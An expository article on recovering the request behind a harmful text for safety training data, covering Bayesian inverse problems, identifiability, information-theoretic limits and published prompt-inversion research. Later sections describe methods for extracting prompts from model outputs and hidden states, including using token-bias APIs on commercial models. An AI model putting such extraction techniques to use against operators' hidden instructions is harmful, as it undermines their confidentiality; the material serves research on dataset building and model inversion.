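# Recovering the request behind a harmful text

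## The task: from a harmful text back to a request

Request recovery is the task of inferring from a finished text what request a person might have given a language model to get it. It matters in AI safety because developers teach models to refuse largely by training them on requests paired with refusals. Some people who build this data start with a harmful text and have a model write a request to match.

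Suppose a dataset builder finds an unsigned letter in a collection of abusive messages. It tells a neighbour to get rid of a barking dog and hints at what will happen otherwise. The builder needs a request that the letter could have answered. This could be "Write an anonymous note that will scare my neighbour into giving up his dog", or a novelist's request for the note that a character finds under the door in chapter two. Either would be an inferred request, meaning one that a model or a person writes afterwards to fit an existing text. The letter doesn't show whether anyone actually made either request.

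Safety training needs a supply of requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method. Beam's developers mixed direct harmful requests with jailbreak attempts, which try to get round a model's refusals. They also added requests that only look harmful, to counter over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. They gave a model each request with the written safety policy, sampled several answers, and used a judge model to discard any answer that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The developers got their requests by attacking their own model in rounds, each time adding the successful attacks to the data for the next round.

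Other sources of harmful requests are expensive or closed. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Safer-Instruct*, cite a cost of at least $60,000 in crowd workers' pay alone for one set of about 40,000 human attempts to provoke a model. They add that commercial models' safety filters make it harder to generate malicious requests automatically. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), no large corpus of genuine adversarial traffic is publicly available. Harmful texts, by contrast, are easy to find. Researchers have compiled large collections of hate speech, and any web crawl contains plenty more.

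### Direct and inverse problems

In mathematics, a direct, or forward, problem runs from causes to effects, and an inverse problem runs from effects back to causes. *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (Waqar, Patel and Simon, 2023) illustrates the difference with a lime. Predicting how warm a lime will be an hour after it leaves the refrigerator is a direct problem. Measuring its temperature now and working out how cold it was at the start is an inverse problem. If nobody noted when the lime came out, the inverse problem is underdetermined, because many combinations of starting temperature and elapsed time fit a single reading equally well.

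With language models, the direct problem goes from a request to a text, and the forward model is the process that produces the text. This is usually a chatbot, whose full input, the prompt, may also include hidden instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same request can yield different texts, and the forward model is therefore a probability distribution, p(text | request). The inverse problem is to recover the request from the text. A reverse model, which developers train or instruct for this purpose, tries to solve it in one step.

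*Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) points out that direct problems very often lose information, so solving the inverse problem would mean gaining some. The letter loses information even though it is longer than either request, because the novelist's purpose was part of the forward model's input but does not appear in the letter.

The standard test of whether a problem has a usable answer goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who called a problem "correctly set" when it is possible and determinate (*Four Lectures on Mathematics*, 1915). Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, gives the modern version, which has three conditions: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is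 ill-posed. Hadamard wrote of the third condition that calculations "can have no meaning in their applications" if an infinitesimal error completely changes their results.

Request recovery can break all three. Existence fails when somebody wrote the text unasked, as an angry neighbour at a kitchen table would have done. Uniqueness fails when the neighbour's request and the novelist's request both lead to the same letter. Stability fails when a trifling edit, say the words "Chapter Two" above the greeting, moves the best guess from a real threat to a piece of fiction. (Text changes in whole words, so what counts as a small change is a matter of judgement.)

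Existence is the easiest condition to overlook. The *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) remarks that mathematicians often take it for granted in inverse problems, because an inverse problem stems from a forward one. That is reasonable for a lime, which must have had some starting temperature. But a text from a web crawl may not have been written in response to a request, and a reverse model will still produce one for it.

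Better observations do not always make the solution unique. Waqar and colleagues recall the question of whether one can hear the shape of a drum. In 1992 Gordon, Webb and Wolpert found two drumheads of different shapes with exactly the same set of frequencies, so even a listener with perfect hearing could not tell them apart. Latz also proves, more generally, that an inverse problem is ill-posed if there are at least two candidate causes and the noise can produce any observation. The theorem concerns noise added to a measurement, but a language model that samples from its full vocabulary is much like this, because it gives every string of words some probability, however small, under every request.

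### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The usual way out is to stop demanding a single answer and to ask how probable each candidate is. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

p(request | text) = p(text | request) × p(request) / p(text)

The likelihood, p(text | request), is the probability of this text given the request. The prior, p(request), is the probability of the request before anyone saw the text. Together they give the posterior, p(request | text), which is the probability of the request given the text. The denominator is the same for every candidate request and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

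An invented example shows how much the posterior depends on the prior. Suppose the request for a note to scare the neighbour yields this exact letter twice as often as the novelist's request does, and these are the only two candidates. If people make the two requests equally often, the posterior is two thirds for the threat and one third for the novel. If people make the novelist's request ten times as often, the same likelihoods give odds of two to ten, and the posterior for the novel rises to five sixths.

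*Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025) stresses that the solution in this approach is the entire posterior distribution, not just its highest point. The prior addresses the ill-posedness by supplying information missing from the data. Latz shows that for large classes of problems the posterior exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data, even where the search for one right answer is hopeless. But a well-defined posterior can still divide evenly between two requests, and it is only as good as the prior and the forward model behind it.

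The prior is a particular problem for harmful texts. In most inverse problems its influence fades as data accumulate, though Waqar and colleagues note that this need not happen where the data cannot determine the answer. A dataset builder has only one text per request, so little data can accumulate. The prior here is how often people really make each harmful request, and the builder turned to harmful texts because information close to this is scarce.

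### Three aims that look alike

Recovering "the request" behind a text can mean finding the one a person actually made, any request that would produce the text, or a plausible request that is good enough to train on. These aims require different evidence, and success at one is little indication of success at the others.

If a person wrote the text unasked, there is no request to recover. Otherwise, only a record, such as a chat log that holds both request and reply, can prove what the request was. Without a record, the best anyone can offer is a posterior over possible requests. Researchers can test how good a method's guesses are by using it on texts whose requests they know, provided those texts and requests resemble the ones of interest.

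Judging whether a request would produce the text requires neither the text's history nor a prior over requests. It requires only the likelihood, which is the probability that the forward model assigns to the text when given the request. *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for making training data in the humanities and social sciences, includes a rough version of this test. A model answers the inferred request, and the method keeps the pair only if the new answer is consistent with the original document. This kind of round-trip check has a loophole. "Copy out the following letter", followed by the letter, reproduces the text better than any natural request could, but hardly anyone would ask for it.

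Checking whether an inferred request is plausible requires evidence from outside the pair of request and text. The builder has to compare inferred requests with real ones, and test whether a model trained on them refuses real harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Reading the requests one at a time isn't enough, because a skew (a systematic difference from real requests) shows up only in the collection as a whole. For example, ten thousand believable requests can all be tidier and more explicit than what people type.

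A request can be useful for training even if nobody made it. In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) took existing pairs of instruction and response and had a model list conditions that the response already met, such as a style or a length. They then added these conditions to the instruction, about seven per example on average, as if the user had asked for them. The researchers knew the original instructions and deliberately departed from them. Training on a mixture of the new examples and ordinary chatbot conversations raised the average score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 25.2 to 54.5 per cent on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. The model had no instruction training beforehand, so the added conditions cannot account for the whole gain, but they were evidently useful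 even though no user had asked for them.

Published methods tend to mix the aims. Safer-Instruct trains its reverse model to predict requests from replies in real ChatGPT conversations, which approximates a posterior for those conversations, but its stated objective is to find a prompt that makes the text as likely as possible. Shi and colleagues reviewed 200 examples by hand, checking whether each request could be a valid query to a language model, and 97 per cent passed. This result is evidence that the requests are plausible, but not that anyone made them or that they would produce the texts.

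A plausible request is normally enough for refusal data, because the purpose is to change what a model does, not to reconstruct an event. But the builder then can't claim that the dataset records what people actually ask for.

### From back-translation to harmful texts

The technique, called back-translation, comes from machine translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million sentence pairs for training an English-to-German system, and 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart. They machine-translated 3.6 million of the German sentences into English, then trained the system to produce the original German from the machine-made English. This improved English-to-German translation by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Pairing the German sentences with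 an empty placeholder instead gained only about half a point for a single system, so the content of the synthetic English mattered.

The accuracy of the back-translation mattered less. Sennrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with reverse systems of different quality. On the 2015 test set, the English-to-German system scored 23.6 without back-translation, 26.0 with the weakest reverse system and 26.6 with a reverse system six points better than the weakest. The weakest system therefore brought four fifths of the benefit. This is encouraging for anyone reconstructing requests from texts, but the comparison is limited. The German largely determines what the English must say because a sentence and its translation carry nearly the same meaning, whereas the letter about the dog leaves more open about what its request said.

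Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, applied the idea to requests, crediting Sennrich. They trained a reverse model on 3,200 human-written pairs, had it write instructions for 502,000 passages from the web, and then had a language model grade every pair. They state that the method assumes some of the text on the web would make a good answer to some instruction, and that a model can predict that instruction. The first assumption covers only some of the text, and the results support this caution. The strictest grading kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve, and training on the ungraded pairs did not improve the model however many they used.

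Later work moved further from recovering the original request. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, had a model rewrite each web text to suit its inferred instruction, and found that this helped more than filtering out bad pairs. Rewriting is a sensible way to make training data, but it is unsuitable for recovering a request because it changes the text to fit the inference. *FineInstructions* (2026) is far larger, with billions of pairs, and models its instructions on about 18 million templates based on real users' queries. Those templates partly serve as a prior over requests, but builders of harmful datasets have no public collection of real requests on that scale.

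Shi and colleagues applied the method to harmful texts within months of Li's paper, and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) later turned harmful web pages into requests with refusals. In translation, and in Li's work, the model learns to produce the real text, and only the input is a guess. A safety dataset cannot use a threatening letter that way. The letter is either left out of the training pair or kept as an example of a bad reply, and the model learns to give a refusal instead. What the model learns to refuse therefore depends on the guessed request.

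## When a text determines its request, and when it does not

Economists have long had to ask how much their data can reveal about a hidden cause. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give an example in *identification*, a dictionary entry on the question. Suppose the average of some measurement equals the difference between two unknown quantities. Enough measurements will determine the difference, but infinitely many pairs of quantities have the same difference, so no amount of data will reveal either quantity separately. Similarly, a text can determine the topic of the request behind it without determining the request's purpose.

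### Identifiability and equivalent requests

An unknown is identifiable if no other value of it would produce the same distribution of observations. For requests, the observations are texts and the distribution is the forward model, p(text | request). Two requests r and r′ are equivalent if

p(text | r) = p(text | r′) for every possible text.

A collection of candidate requests is identifiable if no two different members are equivalent. *A general theory of identification* (2020) states the usual version of this condition for statistical models, which is that the mapping from the unknown to the distribution must be injective. That is, no two different values of the unknown give the same distribution.

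The definition compares whole distributions, so it concerns what an observer could learn from unlimited texts. Even that observer would have to rely on the prior to choose between equivalent requests. Therefore, no method that uses texts alone can recover more than the set of requests equivalent to the true one.

We may be able to recover some features of a request even when we can't recover the exact request. Dufour and Hsiao call a feature identifiable when it has the same value for all equivalent candidates. In their example, only the difference between the two quantities is identifiable, not the quantities themselves. Likewise, if every request equivalent to the true one asks for a threatening letter, we can recover the genre but not the wording.

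Strict equality rarely holds for a language model, because changing one word of a request usually shifts the probabilities of the answers at least slightly. A workable definition therefore needs a tolerance. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) defines the solution of the inverse problem as the set of all prompts whose responses come within a chosen distance of the observed text on a chosen measure of similarity. A looser tolerance includes more prompts. The measure also affects which prompts are included, since one based on shared words can exclude a prompt whose response paraphrases the observed text, while one based on meaning would include it.

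One of their examples shows what such a set might look like. The original prompt was "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" From a single answer, their reverse model produced seven candidates, one of which matched the original word for word. Others asked for a list of pricing strategies, the strengths and weaknesses of competitors' pricing, or tactics a company could use. All seven mention pricing strategies but have little else in common. This suggests, but does not prove, that the topic is identifiable. The seven are only samples, so they may leave out quite different prompts that would have worked as well, and Suhail and colleagues do not report how closely each of the seven reproduces the answer.

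### Which features survive

Topic is usually the easiest feature to recover, because a text and its request are normally about the same thing. It gets harder when the text is short. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) gives the example of the output "Bogota", which could answer a question about the capital of Colombia or one about where to find El Dorado airport. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) reports that its method, which works from as few as five outputs, has trouble with prompts that confine the model to minimal or uninformative responses, such as strings of keyboard characters. The broad topic of a long text is safe to infer, but the model may have invented the details. The letter about the barking dog, for example, could have come from a request for "a nasty note to a neighbour", with the dog supplied by the model.

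A text's format doesn't show whether the request specified it. A numbered list might have been requested, or the chatbot might just tend to number things.

Stated constraints vary more than any other feature in how well they can be recovered from the text, because a constraint leaves strong evidence only if texts rarely meet it by chance. If a model always obeys stated constraints, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one met multiplies the odds that the user stated it by 1/q, where q is the probability that the text would have met it anyway. As a made-up example, suppose that without any instruction, nine answers in ten contain no bullet points and one in 10,000 avoids the letter "e". A text without bullet points then raises the odds of a "no bullet points" instruction by a factor of only 1.1, while a text without an "e" raises the odds of an instruction to avoid that letter 10,000-fold.

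A text contains no evidence of a constraint that the model ignored. Suhail and colleagues give an example in which the user asked for the reason for a pattern in share prices and for "a simple trading strategy with code". The part of the answer that they print contains no code. Their reverse model reconstructed a request for a "brief explanation", which omits the code and adds a request for brevity that the user never made. In another case, it correctly recovered the brand name Semilac, which appears in the answer, but added a question about how to make the advertising campaign effective.

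A user's purpose can influence the text only if the prompt states it, for example by including "for chapter two of my novel". If a stalker and a novelist both type "Write a threatening letter to a former partner" into the same chatbot, their letters come from exactly the same distribution. The two requests are therefore equivalent even under the strict definition, and no analysis of the letter can show whether the stalker or the novelist requested it.

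A text also may not show who asked for it, because a chatbot responds to what its prompt contains about the user, not to the user directly. Short words and simple sentences might be the result of a child's request or of a teacher's request for something a child can read.

Earlier context is also hard to recover because the text depends on the whole prompt, not just the latest request. A user who already has a letter might type "Now make it angrier", and the new letter would reflect both requests. A reverse model that sees only the new letter will probably write a single self-contained request for an angry letter, which the user never typed. It may also include a request for a formal tone, even if that tone was required by the chatbot operator's hidden instructions and not by the user.

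### One letter, four requests

An invented example shows how much this matters for safety labels. An unsigned letter tells a woman that the writer knows where she works now and that she will regret leaving. Suppose someone got the letter from a chatbot, and only four requests are possible. The user may have wanted to threaten a former partner, write a scene for a novel, create a sample for training content moderators, or translate a letter they supplied in another language. The numbers below are also made up.

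| Request | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a former partner | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.120 | 0.13 |
| Scene for a novel | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.48 |
| Sample for training moderators | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.34 |
| Translation | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Any particular letter is very improbable under every request, so the table gives likelihoods relative to the novelist's. The products of prior and relative likelihood add up to 0.935, and dividing each product by this total gives the posterior.

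The letter raises the probability of a real threat only from 10 to 13 per cent, and the novel remains the best guess. But the safety label depends on the purpose of the request. Most policies would have a model refuse the person who wants to frighten a former partner and help the novelist and the moderators' trainer. (The model might either refuse or help with the translation, since the user might be the person who received the letter.) On these numbers, a dataset builder who concludes from the letter that its request was a real threat would be wrong 87 per cent of the time. The builder may still choose to teach the model by pairing a threatening request with a refusal, but cannot infer that request from the letter.

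The result depends on the four likelihoods being close together. This is reasonable for a capable model, because a novelist who asks for a convincing threat should get one. The assumption would fail if the model toned down its fiction or put a warning above every training sample, though copying only the letter would remove the warning. The request for a real threat would become more likely than the other three requests combined only if its relative likelihood rose from 1.2 to above 8.15. A full name, a street address and a car's number plate might raise it that far, since novelists seldom need real ones.

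The letter's source can matter more than its contents. Suppose the letter came from one of a set of accounts that a provider had closed for harassment, and that the prior for a real threat among such accounts is 0.70, with 0.10 for each of the other requests. The same likelihoods then give a posterior of 0.78 for a real threat. A builder who removes the source of each text to keep the dataset tidy may be losing the best evidence of purpose.

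A posterior over requests can be computed even when the text gives no information about which request produced it. Dufour and Hsiao note that data are informative about an unknown only if the likelihood varies with its value. So if a reverse model assigns a 90 per cent probability to a letter being a real threat, that figure may only reflect how often such letters were real threats in its training data.

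### How many guesses must be wrong

Information theory provides a way to measure what a text leaves open. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(request) = −Σ p(request) log₂ p(request)

For M equally likely requests, the entropy is log₂ M bits. The conditional entropy, H(request | text), is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the text, averaged over all possible texts. Subtracting the conditional entropy from the entropy gives the mutual information, I, which is the average number of bits a text carries about its request. In the letter example, reading the letter lowers the entropy from 1.71 bits to 1.64, so this particular letter removes only 0.07 bits of uncertainty.

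Fano's inequality turns information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it in this form for M equally likely possibilities, written here in bits:

P(wrong guess) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely requests, or 10 bits of uncertainty, and a text carries 6 bits of information about which one produced it. The remaining uncertainty, called the conditional entropy, is 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely requests. By Fano's inequality, at least 1 − 7/10, or 30 per cent, of guesses are wrong. This limit applies to every method, because processing a text cannot add information about its request. A larger reverse model or a better instruction may bring the error rate closer to the limit, but not below it. An error rate of 10 per cent is possible only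 if the text carries at least 8 bits.

The true error rate can be far above this minimum. Suppose that the 1,024 requests form 64 groups of 16 equivalent requests, and that a text always reveals its group. Each text then carries exactly 6 bits about its request, but a guess at the exact request is a random choice among 16 and will be wrong 94 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that six texts in ten reveal their request completely and the other four reveal nothing. The average is again 6 bits, but only about 40 per cent of guesses are wrong.

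Harmful texts are probably closer to the case with groups, since most reveal a topic and a genre but few reveal a complete request. This matters less to a builder who needs only the group, because a guess at the group is never wrong in the example. Scarlett and Cevher make the same distinction between exact and approximate recovery. A builder should therefore decide which features the dataset needs before worrying about how much information is missing. The 6 bits may be plenty if the dataset needs the topic, but they are of no use if the label depends on purpose and the groups mix purposes.

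### What more texts can and cannot add

Several texts from the same request can carry more information than one. Scarlett and Cevher show that if the texts are independent given the request, as when a user submits the same words in several fresh conversations, their total information is at most the sum of what each carries separately. Two texts with 6 bits each might therefore supply all 10 bits, and Fano's inequality would no longer rule out perfect recovery, though recovery would not be guaranteed. In the example with 64 groups, another text only reveals the same group again, so the total stays at 6 bits.

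Small differences in likelihood accumulate across texts that come from the same request. Suppose that ten letters to the former partner all came from one request, each with the relative likelihoods in the table. The likelihood of a threat relative to a novel is then 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and the probability of a real threat rises from 0.13 after one letter to 0.52 after ten and 0.89 after twenty.

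When the likelihoods are exactly equal, more data does not change the odds. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) shows that when the data can only narrow an unknown down to a region, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to that region as the data grow. In one of Jiang's examples, every measurement is rounded down to a whole number. The true average could then be anywhere from the observed average to one unit above it, and more measurements do not narrow that range. Within the range, only the prior distinguishes one value from another. For requests, the region is the set of equivalent requests. If the stalker and the novelist typed the same words, a thousand letters would not change the prior odds between them.

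A dataset builder, with only one text per request, gains little from any of this. Nor can a collection of a million texts from different people supply the missing prior. The overall frequency of a text is

p(text) = Σ p(request) × p(text | request)

If two requests have the same likelihood for every text, only the sum of their priors affects this frequency. Whether stalkers account for 1 per cent of that sum or 99 per cent makes no difference to the collection. As in the economists' example, we can infer a combination of two quantities from the texts, but not either one separately. To learn how often people make each request, we need information from outside the texts, such as chat logs or surveys.

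### Unique activations and evil twins

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in a language model, and shows how to recover prompts exactly from those states. This seems to contradict the discussion above, and other researchers have found prompts that look nothing alike but have nearly the same effect. Both findings hold because they concern different stages of the process that turns a prompt into a text.

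A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and it uses the state at the last token to assign a probability to every possible next token. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share the same last-token state is zero. The model must be a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. Its parameters must start from random values drawn from a continuous distribution, and its training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

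The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their last states as a function of the model's parameters. The network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. They then show that training steps cannot move the parameters into the set where it is zero. Someone could still set the parameters by hand so that two prompts share a last state, for example by giving two tokens identical internal representations.

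They also looked for collisions in real models. They compared every pair of 100,000 prompts from four datasets, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two states that coincided. Then they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, can work from left to right because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then fixes that token and moves on to the next. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients to try promising candidates first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average.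 Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on the same model and recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison.

SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Two last states can differ, as the theorem requires, without anyone having a practical way to recover the prompts from them. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained small language models, froze them, and then trained a decoder to reconstruct inputs of up to 512 tokens from the last state. The decoder got about 5 per cent of the tokens right, barely more than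 the 4.7 per cent it got with an untrained model.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts and sampled 100 texts from each with Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. For each prompt, they then searched for a string of tokens that would make those texts as likely as possible, changing one token at a time. The search often produced gibberish that behaved like the original prompt, and they call such strings evil twins. For "Describe the star formation process", they found a string of fragments ending in "of stars efect".

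Melamed and colleagues measured how closely a twin matches the original prompt by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over texts generated from the original, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under the original than under the twin. It is zero only if both prompts give every text the same probability. In five examples that they highlight, the twins had divergences between 1.6 and 4.4. GPT-4, given the same 100 texts and asked for a prompt that could have produced them, wrote fluent guesses with divergences between 12.9 and 19.4. Across all 100 prompts, the best kind of search started from GPT-4's guess and ended closer to the original than that guess in about nine cases out of ten, though some searches never came close. Many twins also worked on other models. When they gave the Vicuna twins to other models, a judge model rated 75 of Gemini Pro's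 100 answers as faithful to the original prompt, compared with 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard of success in their follow-up, *Evil twins are not that evil*. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, a model that continues text but has no chat training, and had it always choose the most probable next token. They collected 208 cases in which a garbled prompt of ten tokens led to exactly the same continuation as a natural passage of about 39 tokens. In one case, the natural passage gave a film critic's name and magazine, the garbled prompt began "pulls proper Ryan", and both led to a sentence about a film being a mess worth seeing. After removing the tokens that did not affect the continuation, they could replace 76.4 per cent of the remaining ones with at least one other token and still get the same continuation. Half of the tokens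 had 15 or fewer such substitutes, but some had so many that the average was about 303. Because the 208 cases include only the search's successes, they show that such prompts exist but not how common they are.

None of this conflicts with the theorem. A divergence of 1.6 is small but not zero, so a twin and its original have different distributions and must have different hidden states. Two prompts can also produce identical continuations from different states. If a model always picks the most probable token, the continuations match as long as the same token is most probable at each step, even if the states otherwise differ.

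The information goes missing when the model turns probabilities into words. Imagine that two prompts give the first word "The" probabilities of 0.61 and 0.60. Their hidden states differ, and SIPIT could tell them apart. Someone who sees only the word "The" has learned almost nothing about which prompt it was. To tell them apart from first words alone, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, that person would need about 26,000 samples. *Language Model Inversion* rests on a similar idea, the hypothesis that one full set of next-token probabilities contains much more detail about a prompt than one text sampled from them. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise treat recovery from outputs as a separate problem, in which the known methods give only approximate answers. (How close trained reverse models come is a matter for experiment.)

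A long text carries more information about its prompt than its first word does, and the divergences show that it can carry much more. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical text is about 80 times as probable under the original prompt as under its twin. For GPT-4's fluent guess about star formation, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", the divergence was 16.3, a factor of about 12 million. Two requests that a person would consider interchangeable can therefore differ greatly for a model. Someone who had the original among the candidates, and knew the model and its whole prompt, could often pick out the original from a single text.

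That does not rescue the inference about purpose. A purpose is compatible with many wordings, and its likelihood is an average over them:

p(text | purpose) = Σ p(text | wording) × p(wording | purpose)

If stalkers and novelists often type similar words, the two averages will be close, even if the model distinguishes sharply between wordings. A builder usually doesn't know which model wrote a text or what hidden instructions it had, and has to average over those too.

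An evil twin, like the request to copy out a letter, can explain a text very well even though no person would type it. To exclude such strings, a builder needs a prior over requests or some other preference for natural wording (a form of regularization).

Recovery from hidden states also lets researchers detect mistakes without knowing the true prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski fed their recovered tokens back into the model and compared the resulting states with the originals. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. There is no comparable test for an inferred request, because a wrong request can produce the observed text with reasonable probability, and the right one will usually produce something different on the next attempt.

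Even a perfect inversion recovers only the prompt. If a stalker and a novelist both typed "Write a threatening letter to a former partner", the model would produce the same hidden states for both. SIPIT could recover every token from those states, but not either person's purpose.

Injectivity does not help when a person wrote the text. The theorem is about transformers, and nobody has recorded the writer's mental states or shown that different motives lead to different texts. Running the finished text through a language model produces a hidden state for every token, but those states encode the text, so SIPIT would recover only the text from them.

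## How much experiments have recovered

Since 2023, several groups have tested prompt recovery on outputs whose prompts they knew. Some gave the reverse model the probabilities behind each word of an answer, some gave it dozens of answers to the same prompt, and some gave it one finished text, which is usually all a dataset builder has.

### Scoring a guess

Most of these experiments use the same four measures, on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match is the percentage of prompts that a method recovers without a single difference. Token F1 gives credit for shared tokens in any order. It combines precision (the share of the guess's tokens that occur in the true prompt) with recall (the share of the true prompt's tokens that occur in the guess):

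F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU, the translation score, counts matching runs of one to four tokens, so word order matters, and it penalizes guesses that are too short. For cosine similarity, an embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows. Two prompts with the same meaning should score close to 100 even if their wording differs.

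None of the four is designed to check whether a guess gets the purpose right. Suppose the true request is "Write a threatening letter from a man to the woman who left him. I need it for my novel." One reverse model returns the same text with "wife" in place of "novel". Another returns "My book needs a menacing note to an ex." If we count words as tokens and ignore punctuation, the scores are as follows.

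| Guess | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, ending "for my wife" | No | 95 | 94 |
| "My book needs a menacing note to an ex" | No | 21 | 0 |

The first guess changes the requester from a novelist to someone threatening his wife, and most policies would have a model refuse that request. The second keeps the purpose but shares only three words with the true request. Cosine similarity would raise the second guess's score, but the first would probably still score higher because it differs from the true request in only one word out of 19.

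### From next-token probabilities

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover a prompt from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B computes for the first token after it.

They first checked whether the list of next-token probabilities holds enough detail. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back, the probabilities of the likely next tokens barely changed, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. Sampled text reveals little about these differences because unlikely tokens almost never appear in it.

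Morris and colleagues then trained T5-base, a model with 222 million parameters, to turn these lists back into prompts. They trained it on instructions from a collection of 2.33 million, each cut off at 64 tokens. On held-out prompts from the same collection, the reverse model recovered 26.6 per cent exactly when the lists came from the base version of Llama-2 7B, which only continues text, and 23.4 per cent when they came from the chat version. Many of its misses were close. For example, it returned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as the same kind of question about *The Catcher in the Rye*, and "a sit-and-go poker tournament" as "a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament".

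Recovery depended on the unlikely tokens too, and was poor until the reverse model had almost the entire list of probabilities. The researchers also trained the same kind of model on sampled answers from the chat version instead of probabilities. It recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 was still 65, compared with 76 from the probabilities.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, more than doubled the exact-match rate for the chat model by using the probabilities at many successive tokens of the answer. The obstacle was size, since each additional token brings another 32,000 numbers. Their method, PILS, gets round this by exploiting the way a model computes its probabilities. Llama-2 7B derives all 32,000 from a hidden state h of only 4,096 numbers. If wᵢ is the fixed list of weights that the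 model holds for token i, then for any two tokens i and j

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

With one token as a reference, the log-probabilities of 4,096 others give 4,096 linear equations, which are normally enough to determine h. An outsider does not know the weights, so they can recover h only up to an unknown linear transformation. This transformation is the same every time, so the reverse model can learn to work with it. Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens in case some equations were redundant.

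The compression also reduces the number of searches needed to use the method on a commercial model. Few services publish full probabilities, but some let users add a bias to a chosen token. Users can then search for the smallest bias that makes that token the model's first choice, which shows how far its log-probability was below that of the original first choice. For each step of the answer, finding the full list for GPT-3.5 Turbo would take a search for each of 100,277 tokens, whereas PILS needs about 4,600.

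With the probabilities for a single token, PILS recovered 24.3 per cent of prompts to the chat version of Llama-2 7B, about the same as the earlier method. These prompts were short, but recovering that many from one hidden state is far better than Badger's decoder managed on longer inputs. With 16 tokens the figure was 40.5 per cent, and a reverse model trained on 32 tokens and tested on 64 reached 51.1 per cent. More tokens help because different parts of an answer relate to different parts of the prompt. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only around the point where fear came up in the answer. The largest gain was on programming prompts, where PILS recovered 60.5 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for the best earlier method.

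A dataset builder cannot use the probabilities behind a text found on the web, because nobody can record them and recomputing them would require the prompt.

### From many sampled texts

Several answers to the same prompt can make up for some of that loss. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) sampled 64 answers to each of 30,000 prompts and trained T5-base to recover each prompt from all 64. Their method, output2prompt, encodes each answer separately to save memory and combines the encodings only when it generates its guess.

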